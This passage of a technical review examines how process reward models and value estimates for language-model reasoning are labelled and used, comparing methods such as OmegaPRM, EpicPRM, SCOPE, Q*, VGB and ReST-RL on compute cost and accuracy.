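The account also omits the compute needed to read each prefix, run tests on generated code, and train the value model. Training on fewer labels can reduce the compute for the value model. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) found that a selected tenth of the rollout-labelled solutions trained a reward model at least as well as the full dataset. The selection favours solutions that mix good and bad steps and have reliable labels. It relies on rollout results already in the dataset, so it doesn't reduce the compute needed for rollouts.

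### Searching for the first error

A process reward model can learn from solutions labelled only up to their first error. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used this to avoid running rollouts from every step. Their method, OmegaPRM, applies a binary search to solutions with wrong answers:

1. The completer writes eight rollouts from the midpoint of the solution.
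2. If any of them reaches the right answer, the program treats the first half as correct and looks for the error in the second half. If all eight fail, it looks in the first half.
3. The program splits the chosen half again and continues until only one step is left.

An 11-step solution needs at most four checks, or 32 rollouts, instead of ten checks and 80 rollouts.

Binary search works only if success is possible before the error and impossible after it, and one misleading check can make it search the wrong half of the solution. Suppose that B, the step at the midpoint, is correct, but there is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts from it fail. If a program labels every step separately, this failure produces one wrong label. In a binary search, it rules out the second half of the solution, where the real error is, so the program marks B or an earlier step as the error. If the completer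 recovers from a real error, the search labels the error as correct and moves on to later steps.

OmegaPRM also saves every rollout. A rollout with a wrong answer contains an error somewhere, so the program can search it too. OmegaPRM gives priority to short wrong rollouts from prefixes that usually lead to success, on the grounds that the model should have avoided those mistakes. This makes such prefixes more common in the training data than in the base model's own output.

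With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 when they ran rollouts from every step. Binary search accounts for only a small part of that 75-fold difference. They divided each solution into about 16 pieces, so the search cut the number of checks by a factor of four, and most of the rest presumably came from reusing rollouts. Labels from the same tree overlap heavily because the solutions share their opening steps, and Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the labels.

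The resulting reward model was somewhat better than the alternatives. Weighting a vote among 64 Gemini Pro solutions by its scores gave 69.4% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 67.6% for a model trained on the human labels of PRM800K and 67.2% for an unweighted vote.

### More rollouts for harder problems

Using a fixed number of rollouts wastes compute on easy problems and may produce no correct answer on hard ones. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, adjusted the number to the problem. Their method, EpicPRM, starts with 16 rollouts from the bare question and adds more, up to 72 in their efficiency test, until at least ten have succeeded. It then uses the resulting number of rollouts for the steps of that problem.

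EpicPRM also changes where the binary search begins. In 22,000 wrong solutions, the first error tended to come early in hard problems and late in easy ones, so the search starts before the midpoint for hard problems and after it for easy ones. Sun and colleagues compared the cost of three searches on the same 800 wrong solutions:

| Search | Steps checked | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
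| One step after another | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| EpicPRM | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Binary search used 45% fewer tokens than checking the steps in order. This saving is smaller than its theoretical advantage suggests because a sequential search can stop at the first error, which it did after about five steps on average. EpicPRM's new starting point reduced the number of checks by only 3%, so nearly all of its additional saving came from using fewer rollouts per check.

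EpicPRM's total saving of 64% also depends on the baseline. The other two searches used 48 rollouts per check, six times the common choice of eight, while EpicPRM averaged about 28. Checking the steps in order with eight rollouts each would have given less precise labels but taken only about 34,000 rollouts, half as many as EpicPRM.

EpicPRM has its own biases. It labels a step as wrong if the estimated success rate after it is at most half the rate from the bare question. This catches many errors that a completer can repair. If the completer solves a problem 80% of the time but only 25% of the time after a certain mistake, the mistake is labeled 0, whereas a hard label from eight rollouts would usually be 1. But the rule can also reject sound steps. If A and B come directly after the question, the base model's success rate from the question is 0.20, so the threshold is 0.10 and B is labeled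 wrong while A passes, even if both are sound.

Sun and colleagues also weighted the rollouts when calculating the share that succeeded, because they considered a simple count too dependent on chance. Each rollout's weight is the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model, so unlikely rollouts count for more. The unweighted share is unbiased, so the weighting adds a bias whenever correct and incorrect rollouts differ in perplexity.

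A reward model trained on EpicPRM's 50,000 labeled steps did well for the size of its dataset. When used to select among 128 solutions by Gemma2-9B, it reached 61.8% accuracy on MATH, compared with 62.2% for a model trained on PRM800K and 55.8% for one trained on Math-Shepherd, both much larger datasets. On ProcessBench, its F1 was 35.5, compared with 41.1 for the PRM800K model and 26.6 for the Math-Shepherd model.

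### Merging steps instead of completing them

SCOPE, by Xu and colleagues, merges equivalent steps from 64 solutions to each problem and runs no separate rollouts. It uses each solution both as training text and as evidence about the steps in it. On 100 problems, Math-Shepherd took 19.8 times as many GPU hours as SCOPE, and OmegaPRM took 9.8 times as many. OmegaPRM was therefore about twice as fast as Math-Shepherd in this test, whereas Luo and colleagues reported a 75-fold gain. Xu and colleagues point out that typical solutions have fewer than ten steps, so a binary search can skip only a few.

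SCOPE uses more compute to recognise equivalent steps than to write the solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model took 192 GPU hours to generate the solutions, and a 32-billion-parameter model took another 280 to translate them into code. Standardising the code and merging the steps took seconds. The published total is about 542 GPU hours, 70 more than generation and translation combined.

The translation improves the labels, but most of the saving doesn't depend on it. When Xu and colleagues merged steps only if their wording matched, 92% of the steps remained distinct, compared with 65.5% for the full method. Accuracy in choosing among eight solutions fell from 64.9% to 64.0%, and F1 on ProcessBench fell from 54.4 to 50.6. A developer with a small budget might accept these losses to avoid more than half of the cost.

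Merging more steps than the code justifies did more harm. About 27% of steps contain explanation but no calculation, so they translate into a comment without code. SCOPE normally keeps these steps separate. Treating them all as identical or leaving them out of the tree further reduced the number of distinct steps, but F1 fell to 44.6 in both cases.

SCOPE's labels are imprecise because it has only about 1.5 solutions per distinct step, so most labels are close to single outcomes. SCOPE can also introduce bias when its translation into code is wrong. That code covers mainly arithmetic and common mathematical functions, so the method would be harder to use on problems in areas such as abstract algebra. EpicPRM is more precise but much slower. It took about 1,040 GPU hours to make 50,000 labels, or roughly 48 per GPU hour, while SCOPE made nearly 3,000 per GPU hour.

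### Labels from a single reading

Many training sets include a worked solution to each problem, but rollouts use only its final answer. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) has a language model compare each new solution with the worked one. The model writes a single evaluation of all the steps. For each step, it identifies the relevant parts of the worked solution, explains its judgement, and labels the step correct or incorrect. One step may correspond to several in the worked solution, or several steps to one.

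On MATH, this took an average of 4,591 tokens and 15.5 seconds per solution, compared with 10,569 tokens and 40.5 seconds for rollouts on the same hardware. SPARE therefore used 2.3 times fewer tokens and was 2.6 times faster. Its labels were about as accurate as those from rollouts when Rizvi and colleagues compared both with their own judgements:

| Labels | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 87.3% | 76.4% |
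| SPARE | 87.5% | 76.2% |

The test covered only 30 solutions from GSM8K and 56 from MATH, too few to show which method is more accurate. In this sample, SPARE accepted most correct steps but missed many errors, while rollouts caught most errors but rejected many correct steps. Reward models trained on SPARE labels also missed many errors. One with 3 billion parameters accepted 85.0% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench but found the first error in only 11.1% of the flawed ones.

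The larger change is that SPARE's labels measure whether a step is sound, regardless of which model has to continue from it. They can therefore replace rollouts for detecting errors, but not for estimating the base model's chance of success.

*AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) estimates the chance of success without rollouts from each step. It first trained a verifier to predict the final outcome from every prefix, then marked a step as the first error if the predicted chance of success fell by at least half. Labelling a solution took 127 tokens on GSM8K and 273 on MATH, barely more than the length of the solution, compared with 2,808 and 21,626 for rollouts.

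These counts exaggerate the saving in two ways. The rollout figures equal about five complete solutions per step, which suggests they count the prefix again for each rollout, although reading a token takes less compute than writing one. The counts also leave out the solutions needed to train the verifier. Lu and colleagues used 100 solutions per question on GSM8K, or about 94 million tokens if they were of average length. Labelling all of their roughly 75,000 GSM8K solutions with rollouts would take about 210 million tokens, so the overall saving is closer to a factor of two. The saving would grow if they used the same verifier to label more solutions.

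Reward models trained on either kind of label were about equally good at choosing among five solutions, differing by at most 1.2 percentage points. With AutoPSV, however, any systematic error in the verifier passes into the labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also replaces repeated rollouts with a single pass through a model, and bases its labels on the model's log-probabilities.

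### A random policy as completer

In games, a program that plays random moves can replace a language model as the completer. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play 2048, a tile-merging puzzle, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The model takes three to six seconds to reason about one move, and a game of 2048 can last hundreds of moves, so a single rollout with the model could take more than ten minutes. *ProAct* estimated values with random moves instead. A program can play more than 1,000 random games of 2048 in under three seconds.

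The estimates are precise, but they are for a player who moves at random. In 2048, where nearly every game earns some points, they still produced large gains when each position was given 100 or 1,000 random games. With ten, the values were so noisy that the model learned less than it did from immediate rewards alone. In Sokoban, ten games worked better than 100 or 1,000.

Yu and colleagues explain the Sokoban result by noting that random play rarely succeeds, so averaging over many games dilutes the few successes and makes all moves look alike. This explanation is incomplete, because averaging more games doesn't change the expected difference between two moves, and their training method rescales the differences anyway. Another possibility is that more games bring the estimates closer to the random player's true values, and that those values are a poor guide for a skilled player.

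The saving doesn't carry over to written solutions, because random text almost never reaches a correct answer. The nearest equivalent is a small language model, which uses less compute for the same reason and has a milder form of the same bias.

### Long reasoning traces

Models that reason at length may write thousands of tokens before answering. The compute needed for completions grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in the solution, because a longer solution has more steps to label and each completion is also longer. The table gives the number of new steps for one solution.

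| Steps in the solution | Eight rollouts per step | Fitted Q-iteration with six candidates | One stronger completion per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 24 | 10 |
| 11 | 440 | 60 | 55 |
| 100 | 39,600 | 594 | 4,950 |
| 400 | 638,400 | 2,394 | 79,800 |

A 400-step solution may need 400 rounds of fitted Q-iteration, and scoring 2,394 candidates in each round would take nearly a million scores. The amount of scoring therefore also grows with the square of the solution's length, so the method may save less computation on long solutions than it appears to. Errors can build up over many more rounds too.

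Estimating a value after every token is more expensive still. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) does this to find single tokens at which the chance of success suddenly drops. With *N* rollouts from each of *T* tokens, the number of new tokens is

$$N\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2} \approx \frac{N T^2}{2}$$

For eight rollouts and a trace of 10,000 tokens, this is about 400 million tokens for one solution.

Most researchers therefore measure values at fewer points. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) starts continuations only at checkpoints placed every *s* tokens, which requires $N(\lceil K/s \rceil + 1)$ continuations for a trace of *K* tokens. With checkpoints every 500 tokens and eight continuations from each, a 10,000-token trace needs 168 continuations. If each is as long as the rest of the trace, they total 840,000 tokens, or 6.7 billion for 8,000 questions. The 11-step solutions in the account above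 need about 90 million, at roughly 25 tokens per step. Wider spacing reduces the number of tokens proportionally, but researchers then can't tell where between two checkpoints the chance of success changed.

Binary search saves more computation on long traces than on short ones, since a 400-step trace needs at most nine checks. But a model that reasons at length often makes a mistake and corrects it later, so there may be no point after which every rollout fails. In that case, the search may return a step that had little effect on the outcome.

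*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* spreads its completions across many traces instead of measuring any one trace closely. It built its dataset of 2.5 million reasoning traces by generating several partial solutions to each problem and starting several completions at random points in each. The number of completions doesn't depend on the length of the trace, so the number of generated tokens grows only in proportion to length. Four completions from random points in a 10,000-token trace would add about 20,000 tokens, a fortieth of what the checkpoints require. Each prefix then has very few outcomes, so the value model has to average out the noise across many traces. The paper also recommends generating the traces with a model that uses less compute, such as a smaller model trained to imitate a large reasoning model, although the labels then measure the smaller model's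 chance of success.

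## How well do the estimates guide a search for solutions?

Value-guided search uses a value model while the base model is still writing a solution, rather than to choose among finished ones. It can abandon a poor prefix early and use the saved tokens to extend better ones, but its result depends on many successive estimates instead of one.

### Best-first search in Q*

Wang and colleagues proposed the three kinds of label in June 2024 as part of a search method called Q*. Q* adapts A*, a 1968 algorithm for finding the shortest path between two places. A* scores each place it could visit next by *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the distance travelled so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance that remains. It then continues from the place with the lowest score, which is called best-first search. If *h* never overestimates the remaining distance, A* finds the shortest path.

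In Q*, the places are prefixes, and a higher score is better:

$$f(s) = g(s) + \lambda \max_{a \in C_6(s)} \hat{Q}(s, a)$$

The term after λ is *h*, the highest estimated Q-value among six next steps that the base model proposes after prefix *s*. The term *g* summarises scores for the steps already written. Wang and colleagues set λ, the weight on *h*, to 1. The search runs as follows:

1. The program starts a list that contains only the question.
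2. It removes the prefix with the highest *f* from the list. If this prefix is a complete solution, the search returns it.
3. Otherwise, the base model proposes six next steps. The program appends each one to the prefix and adds the six longer prefixes to the list.
4. The program goes back to step 2.

Unused prefixes stay on the list, so the search can return to one of them if the scores on its current branch fall. Wang and colleagues used this search to collect six complete solutions to each question and kept the one with the highest *f*.

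They defined *g* differently for each test. On GSM8K, it was the lowest score that a process reward model trained on PRM800K gave to any step so far. On MATH, it was zero, because PRM800K includes problems from the MATH test set. On MBPP, a set of entry-level Python tasks, it was −0.5 if the code so far had a basic fault such as a mismatched bracket.

A*'s guarantee of finding an optimal solution doesn't extend to searches guided by these estimates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, contrasts the guarantees available in classical search with the heuristic use of learned value functions. In a search for the highest score, the guarantee requires *h* to be at least the true optimal value. The optimal Q-value meets this condition, but it is 1 after almost every prefix, so it rarely helps the search choose between them. Useful estimates are lower after worse prefixes, so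 they often fall below the optimal value and lose the guarantee.

A* also adds two distances, whereas Q* on GSM8K adds the lowest step score, which judges soundness, to an estimated chance of success. The lowest step score can fall but never rise as a solution grows, so it biases the search towards shorter prefixes whether or not they are better.

### What the search gained

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In the "best-of-N" column, the base model wrote several complete solutions and the value model chose one. The two Llama rows are for versions of Llama that were fine-tuned differently.

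| Base model and test | One answer | Best-of-N | Search, *g* = 0 | Search with *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, GSM8K | 65.2 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-2-7b, MATH | 41.9 | 46.8 | 49.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-Math-7b, MATH | 50.8 | 54.3 | 55.4 | – |
| CodeQwen1.5-7b, MBPP | 74.6 | 75.0 | – | 77.0 |

Search did better than best-of-N every time, but on the mathematics tests most of the improvement came from choosing among finished solutions. On GSM8K, choosing added 9.3 points and search added another 4.3. On MBPP, the gain from search was ten problems out of 500. Wang and colleagues published no MBPP result without the penalty for faulty syntax, so part of that gain may come from the penalty rather than the value model.

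The search also generated more text. Six ordinary 11-step solutions contain 66 steps. Taken literally, the formula for *f* requires six candidate steps after every new prefix to score it. A single 11-step solution would take 366 steps even if the search never switched branches, and six separate searches would take almost 2,200. A program could generate fewer steps by scoring each prefix with the estimated Q-value of its last step, but six searches would still take 396. The paper reports neither token counts nor the number of solutions behind its best-of-N figures. Some of the search's advantage may therefore come from extra computation.

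The Q* scores are now out of date. GPT-4 already solved 92.0% of GSM8K in the Q* paper's comparison. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports 78.0% on MATH for Qwen3-8B without search, over 20 points above the best Q* result, and 81.7% on MBPP for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Test conditions may differ, and both Qwen models are small and well below the best available.

### The missing comparison of labels

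Wang and colleagues write that rollouts "could be the most effective and robust way" to collect labels, but they published results only for rollout labels. Their accuracy figures therefore don't show whether fitted Q-iteration or completions by GPT-4 would have guided the search better.

In the closest later comparison, *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared hard labels from 16 rollouts per step with labels that combine a solution's real outcome with the value model's current estimates along the way. The mixing parameter is 0.95, so without discounting, the real outcome gets 77% of the weight when it is five steps away and 60% when it is ten steps away.

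Xi and colleagues tested both with a beam search that kept eight prefixes and proposed eight next steps for each. BabyAI is a simulated grid world in which the model follows written instructions. The last column shows how many times more tokens it took to produce the rollout labels.

| Test | Hard rollout labels | Partly bootstrapped labels | Relative tokens for rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 70.5 | 76.0 | 1.9 |
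| BabyAI | 88.3 | 89.8 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K | 70.1 | 73.4 | 1.5 |

The partly bootstrapped labels did better with less compute, but the two value models differed in more than their labels. One learned from 16 different solutions to each task and the other from the steps of a single solution. AgentPRM also trains its model to predict the change in value from one step to the next. Hard labels from 16 rollouts are also a weak baseline when most steps can lead to success, because nearly all the labels are then 1.

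The result doesn't answer the question that Wang and colleagues left open. The bootstrapped labels are based on the agent's actual next steps, not a maximum over candidates, and they depend mostly on real outcomes. They are therefore more like labels from a single solution than labels from fitted Q-iteration. Xi and colleagues also didn't test completions by a stronger model.

### How small errors build up

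A search that follows one prefix to the end depends on many good choices in a row. If it needed the right choice at every step and made it 98% of the time, it would solve 80% of 11-step problems but only 13% of 100-step problems. In written reasoning, a model can repair a mistake, but small errors can still add up over many steps.

Rohatgi and colleagues analyse this for guided sampling, which picks each next step with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the estimated value of the resulting prefix. With exact values, it produces correct solutions in the same proportions as the base model does. In their example with the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, the estimates are 10% too high for texts ending in *a*. The expected surplus of *a*'s grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length,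 so the surplus becomes larger relative to the random variation as texts get longer.

The next table shows the effect as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same text. The figures use a normal approximation.

| Letters in the text | Distance from the correct distribution |
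|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

At first, a text four times as long has about twice the distance, as expected if the effect grows with the square root of length.

Unlike that error, the error in a second example lowers the reward. The base model writes 0s and 1s at random, and the reward rises with the number of 1s in the text. With the penalty that Rohatgi and colleagues chose for moving away from the base model, the best policy writes a 1 about 73% of the time. Suppose the value model gives each text the correct value of the text without its last digit. Its estimates are never off by more than a factor of 1.9, but it gives the two possible next digits the same score. Guided sampling then writes a 1 only half the time, as the base model does without guidance.

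A lag would have the same effect on steps A and B. The value model would score both at 0.20, the value of the prefix before them, and their scores would differ only after the next step. A search that can't backtrack would already have chosen between them by then.

### A random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues use such late information by letting the search delete steps. Their algorithm, VGB, generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for approximate counting. It moves around the tree of possible texts one step at a time:

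1. With probability ½, it stays where it is, which ensures that its long-run behaviour settles down.
2. Otherwise, it either deletes the last step of the current prefix *s* or appends a new one. Deletion has weight $\hat{V}(s)$, and appending step *a* has weight $\pi(a \mid s)\,\hat{V}([s;a])$.
3. At the bare question it can only append, and at a finished solution it can only delete.

Mistakes in the values partly cancel because of how the weights are chosen. Let *P*(*s*) be the probability that the base model writes *s*. Multiplying all the weights at *s* by *P*(*s*) doesn't change the probability of any move. Deletion then has weight $P(s)\hat{V}(s)$, and appending *a* has weight $P([s;a])\hat{V}([s;a])$. Appending *a* to *s* therefore has the same weight as deleting *a* from $[s;a]$.

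In a walk with this symmetry, the time spent at each place is proportional to the total weight of the moves from it. A finished solution has only one move from it, so its share of the time is proportional to its probability under the base model times its reward. The estimates for unfinished prefixes aren't part of that product, so they affect how quickly the walk reaches different places but not the relative time it spends at each finished solution in the long run.

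Suppose a value model swaps the values of the two steps in the running example, giving A 0.10 and B 0.30, and the program can check final answers. With guided sampling, 75% of the correct solutions would pass through B. The walk also goes to B three times as often as to A, but 75% of its moves from B delete that step, compared with 25% of its moves from A. In the long run, 75% of the correct solutions it visits pass through A, the same share as under the base model.

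This correction takes time. If the program stopped at the first correct solution, only half of the solutions would pass through A. To save time, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped their walks at the first finished text, and they acknowledge that this can bias the results.

The main guarantee assumes that the program has access to the true reward of every finished text and that each unfinished text's estimated value is within a fixed factor of its true value. The finished texts can then match the correct distribution as closely as desired. The number of moves grows roughly with the square of the text's length, and larger errors in the estimates require more moves. A walk often stops at an unfinished text and has to be rerun, which raises the total to roughly the cube of the length, although a small modification brings it back to the square. Guided sampling needs only one move per step of the text.

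If the estimates are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker. The walk still produces most of the texts it should, each with a reasonable share of its proper probability, but the bound on the number of moves grows with the fifth power of the length.

Even the weaker guarantee requires estimates that are accurate in relative terms, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. An estimate of 0.001 for a true value of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the squared error, but it is wrong by a factor of ten. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee from only a bound on the differences between the estimates and the true values. The theory is therefore least useful for hard problems, where most values are close to zero.

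The experiments were small and mostly measured variety or closeness to the correct distribution:

- On the task with three letters, now with a trained value model, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than guided sampling did, and its advantage grew with length.
- On a task designed to make the values at many positions hard to learn, VGB found successful texts in less time.
- A small network completed strings of brackets from an unusual opening. No setting of the two competing methods was both more accurate and more varied than VGB.
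- Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92.2 to 69.8 but was about level with guided sampling on two other measures.
- The same model wrote sentences without the letter "e". GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, found VGB's sentences more coherent.

None of these tests measures accuracy on mathematics problems, and Rohatgi and colleagues say that the benefits largely require more computation. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader family of random walks that can return to earlier prefixes. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) also uses randomness, but not this kind of walk. It randomly accepts or resamples steps, using both their soundness and their estimated value, because always taking the highest-scoring step can exploit a value model's errors.

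### When a larger search does worse

A larger search may not compensate for a poor value model, and the running example shows why. Suppose a program can check final answers, and a search commits to either A or B, choosing A 80% of the time. The base model then writes some number of final steps after the chosen step. Without guidance, it writes the same number of complete solutions, choosing A or B separately for each. The table gives the chance that at least one answer is right.

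| Final steps written | No guidance | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| 12 | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Guidance clearly helps when there is only one attempt. With many attempts, unguided sampling tries both steps anyway, while a guided search that chose B makes every attempt from the wrong step.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found the same pattern in practice. It compared beam search with sampling complete solutions on coverage, the share of problems where the method found at least one correct solution. The table shows how many percentage points beam search was ahead or behind on MATH, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the base model. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

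| Guide for the search | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

The search fell behind even though it generated eight next steps for every prefix it kept, and therefore much more text per finished solution. On problems harder than any in the training data, the value model's deficit at 32 solutions grew to 32.8 points.

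To find the cause, Yu and colleagues ran rollouts from the candidate prefixes and counted a prefix as valid if at least one rollout succeeded. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, valid prefixes were available at every step, but the search discarded them all at some step. Generating more candidates barely helped and sometimes hurt, which is consistent with maximisation bias.

Coverage is a hard measure for a search to do well on, because it rewards variety and does not test whether the right answer can be picked out. It matters most when answers can be checked, for example by running tests on code. For someone who can generate only one solution, the same results support using search.

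How a search divides its computation among possible steps also affects the results. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) studied a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. With Llama-2-7B, the search's accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly and then fell as the computation budget grew. The search spent most of its budget on a few steps and hardly tried the others.

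The proposed alternative, ReSCALE, keeps the same base model and value model but changes how the search chooses a step. It adds random noise to the initial scores, then eliminates candidates in rounds. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation, the best four get two more each, and the best two of those get four more each. A high initial score for one candidate therefore can't prevent the others from being tried.

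| Budget on GSM8K | Tokens | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| Large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

In a separate test, removing the knockout contest lowered ReSCALE's accuracy by 4.7 points, while removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. The decline therefore came largely from the search rule rather than the value model alone. But even with the better rule, using roughly ten times as many tokens raised accuracy by only about three points.

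### Value-guided search for code

In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian and colleagues first train the base model with reinforcement learning and then train a value model on its rollouts. The reward is the share of tests that a program passes, so a partly working program earns something. The value model learns the average reward after each line of code and guides a tree search:

1. Starting from the question, the program moves down the tree. At each point it picks the line with the highest sum of its average value and a bonus for lines it has rarely tried.
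2. When it reaches a prefix without any branches, the base model writes five complete solutions from there. The first line of each becomes a new branch.
3. The value model scores the new branches, and the program averages these scores into the values of all the earlier prefixes on the path.
4. After 20 rounds, the value model scores all the complete solutions, up to 100 of them, and the program returns the best one.

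The next table gives average scores, from 0 to 100, on six sets of programming problems. Every method except the single answer chose from 100 solutions.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 50.3 | 56.3 |
| Choice by an outcome reward model | 53.1 | 59.2 |
| Choice by a process reward model | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| Tree search with the outcome reward model | 53.8 | 58.8 |
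| Tree search with the value model | 61.5 | 65.2 |
| The same search after training the base model | 68.9 | 67.3 |

With Qwen3-8B, the value model's gain over the strongest alternative is 7.7 points. Zhoubian and colleagues describe it as 11.2%, but that is the gain over a single answer. The value model also had an advantage over the competing reward models because it had trained on programming problems with solutions from the model it was guiding. One competitor had learned general human preferences, and the other came from work on mathematics.

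A better-controlled experiment used one trained base model and one value model on 500 problems from APPS, another set of programming tasks. A single answer passed 56.5% of the tests on average. Using the value model to choose among 260 complete solutions raised this to 61.9%, and the tree search reached 64.2% in about the same time, 41.5 seconds per problem. Choosing among solutions accounts for 5.4 of the 7.7 points gained, and guiding the search accounts for the other 2.3. The split is similar to that in the Q* results on mathematics, but here extra computation can't explain the advantage of the search.

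The value model remained useful after some change in the base model. When Zhoubian and colleagues combined the trained base model with a value model made for its untrained version, the score on APPS was 63.0%, only 1.2 points below the score with the matching value model. *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026) warns that outdated values can misrank candidates, but the drop here was small.

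The value model made for the untrained version of Qwen3-8B also helped with mathematics, although it had not been trained on it. It raised accuracy on MATH from 78.0% to 82.8%, but by only 0.4 points on the harder Omni-MATH. The published comparison does not include majority voting, which often improves mathematics scores without a value model.

Long reasoning traces need larger search units than lines, so *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* runs a beam search over blocks of text. Its value model predicts whether a trace will end in a correct answer, a wrong answer, or no answer within the length limit.

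### Choosing an agent's actions

An agent often can't backtrack, because deleting the text that ordered a purchase doesn't cancel the purchase. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses tree search only during training, when the environment can be reset, and gives the trained agent only one attempt. During testing, the agent samples five actions, a model with 1.3 billion parameters scores them, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score.

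Zhai and colleagues trained the scoring model on pairs of actions instead of directly on the values from the tree search. The search ran for at most 30 rounds per task, so they considered its values too imprecise to learn directly, but good enough to tell better actions from worse ones. At each point along the best attempt, they paired the action taken there with the lowest-valued alternative, and the model learned which was better. Its scores can rank actions that follow the same history, but they aren't probabilities of success, so a best-first search couldn't use them to compare distant branches.

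The table shows average rewards (between 0 and 1) on 100 test tasks from WebShop and 100 from HotPotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. All the training data came from attempts by Phi-3-mini.

| Agent | WebShop alone | WebShop with scores | HotPotQA alone | HotPotQA with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
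| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The scores helped every agent, including some much stronger than Phi-3-mini, which generated the training data. A developer can therefore explore with a cheap model and use the scores to guide an expensive one whose weights they cannot access. The gains were largest for Phi-3-mini, as one would expect if values estimated from its data fit its own behaviour best.

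Zhai and colleagues also let Phi-3-mini make five full attempts at each task and kept the one with the highest true reward. The kept attempts averaged 0.50 on WebShop and 0.34 on HotPotQA. Guidance at each action did clearly better on WebShop without access to any true rewards, but the difference on HotPotQA amounts to a single question.

The contrast may be due to how well the scoring model ranks actions. On new tasks, it picked the better action of a pair 83% of the time on WebShop but only 67% on HotPotQA. HotPotQA rewards are all or nothing, and the tree search stopped at its first success, which left few visits for judging the other actions. On WebShop, sampling more actions raised the average reward from 0.30 with one action to 0.50 with three and 0.61 with five, but only to 0.63 with seven.

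## Do value estimates help train reasoning models?

Unlike search, which takes extra computation on every new problem, training changes the base model so that it writes better steps without a search. Developers train most reasoning models with policy gradients. The model writes solutions, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the tokens in better solutions more likely. Value estimates could improve these updates by showing which tokens contributed to a correct answer, but many developers train without them.

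### Policy gradients and baselines

Let θ be the model's parameters and $J$ its average reward. Here each action $a_t$ is a single token. The policy gradient, the direction that raises $J$ fastest, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\right]$$

Each gradient in the sum is the change in parameters that makes one token more likely. The advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ sets the size and sign of that change, so a token with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

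The simplest choice for $\hat{A}_t$ is the final reward. Every token of a correct solution then becomes more likely, including useless ones, and a wrong solution has no effect. The average over many solutions is right, but single solutions give very noisy gradients. Subtracting a baseline, such as the value of the prefix, reduces the noise. It doesn't change the average gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the token being scored, because the probabilities of all possible tokens always sum to 1:

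$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

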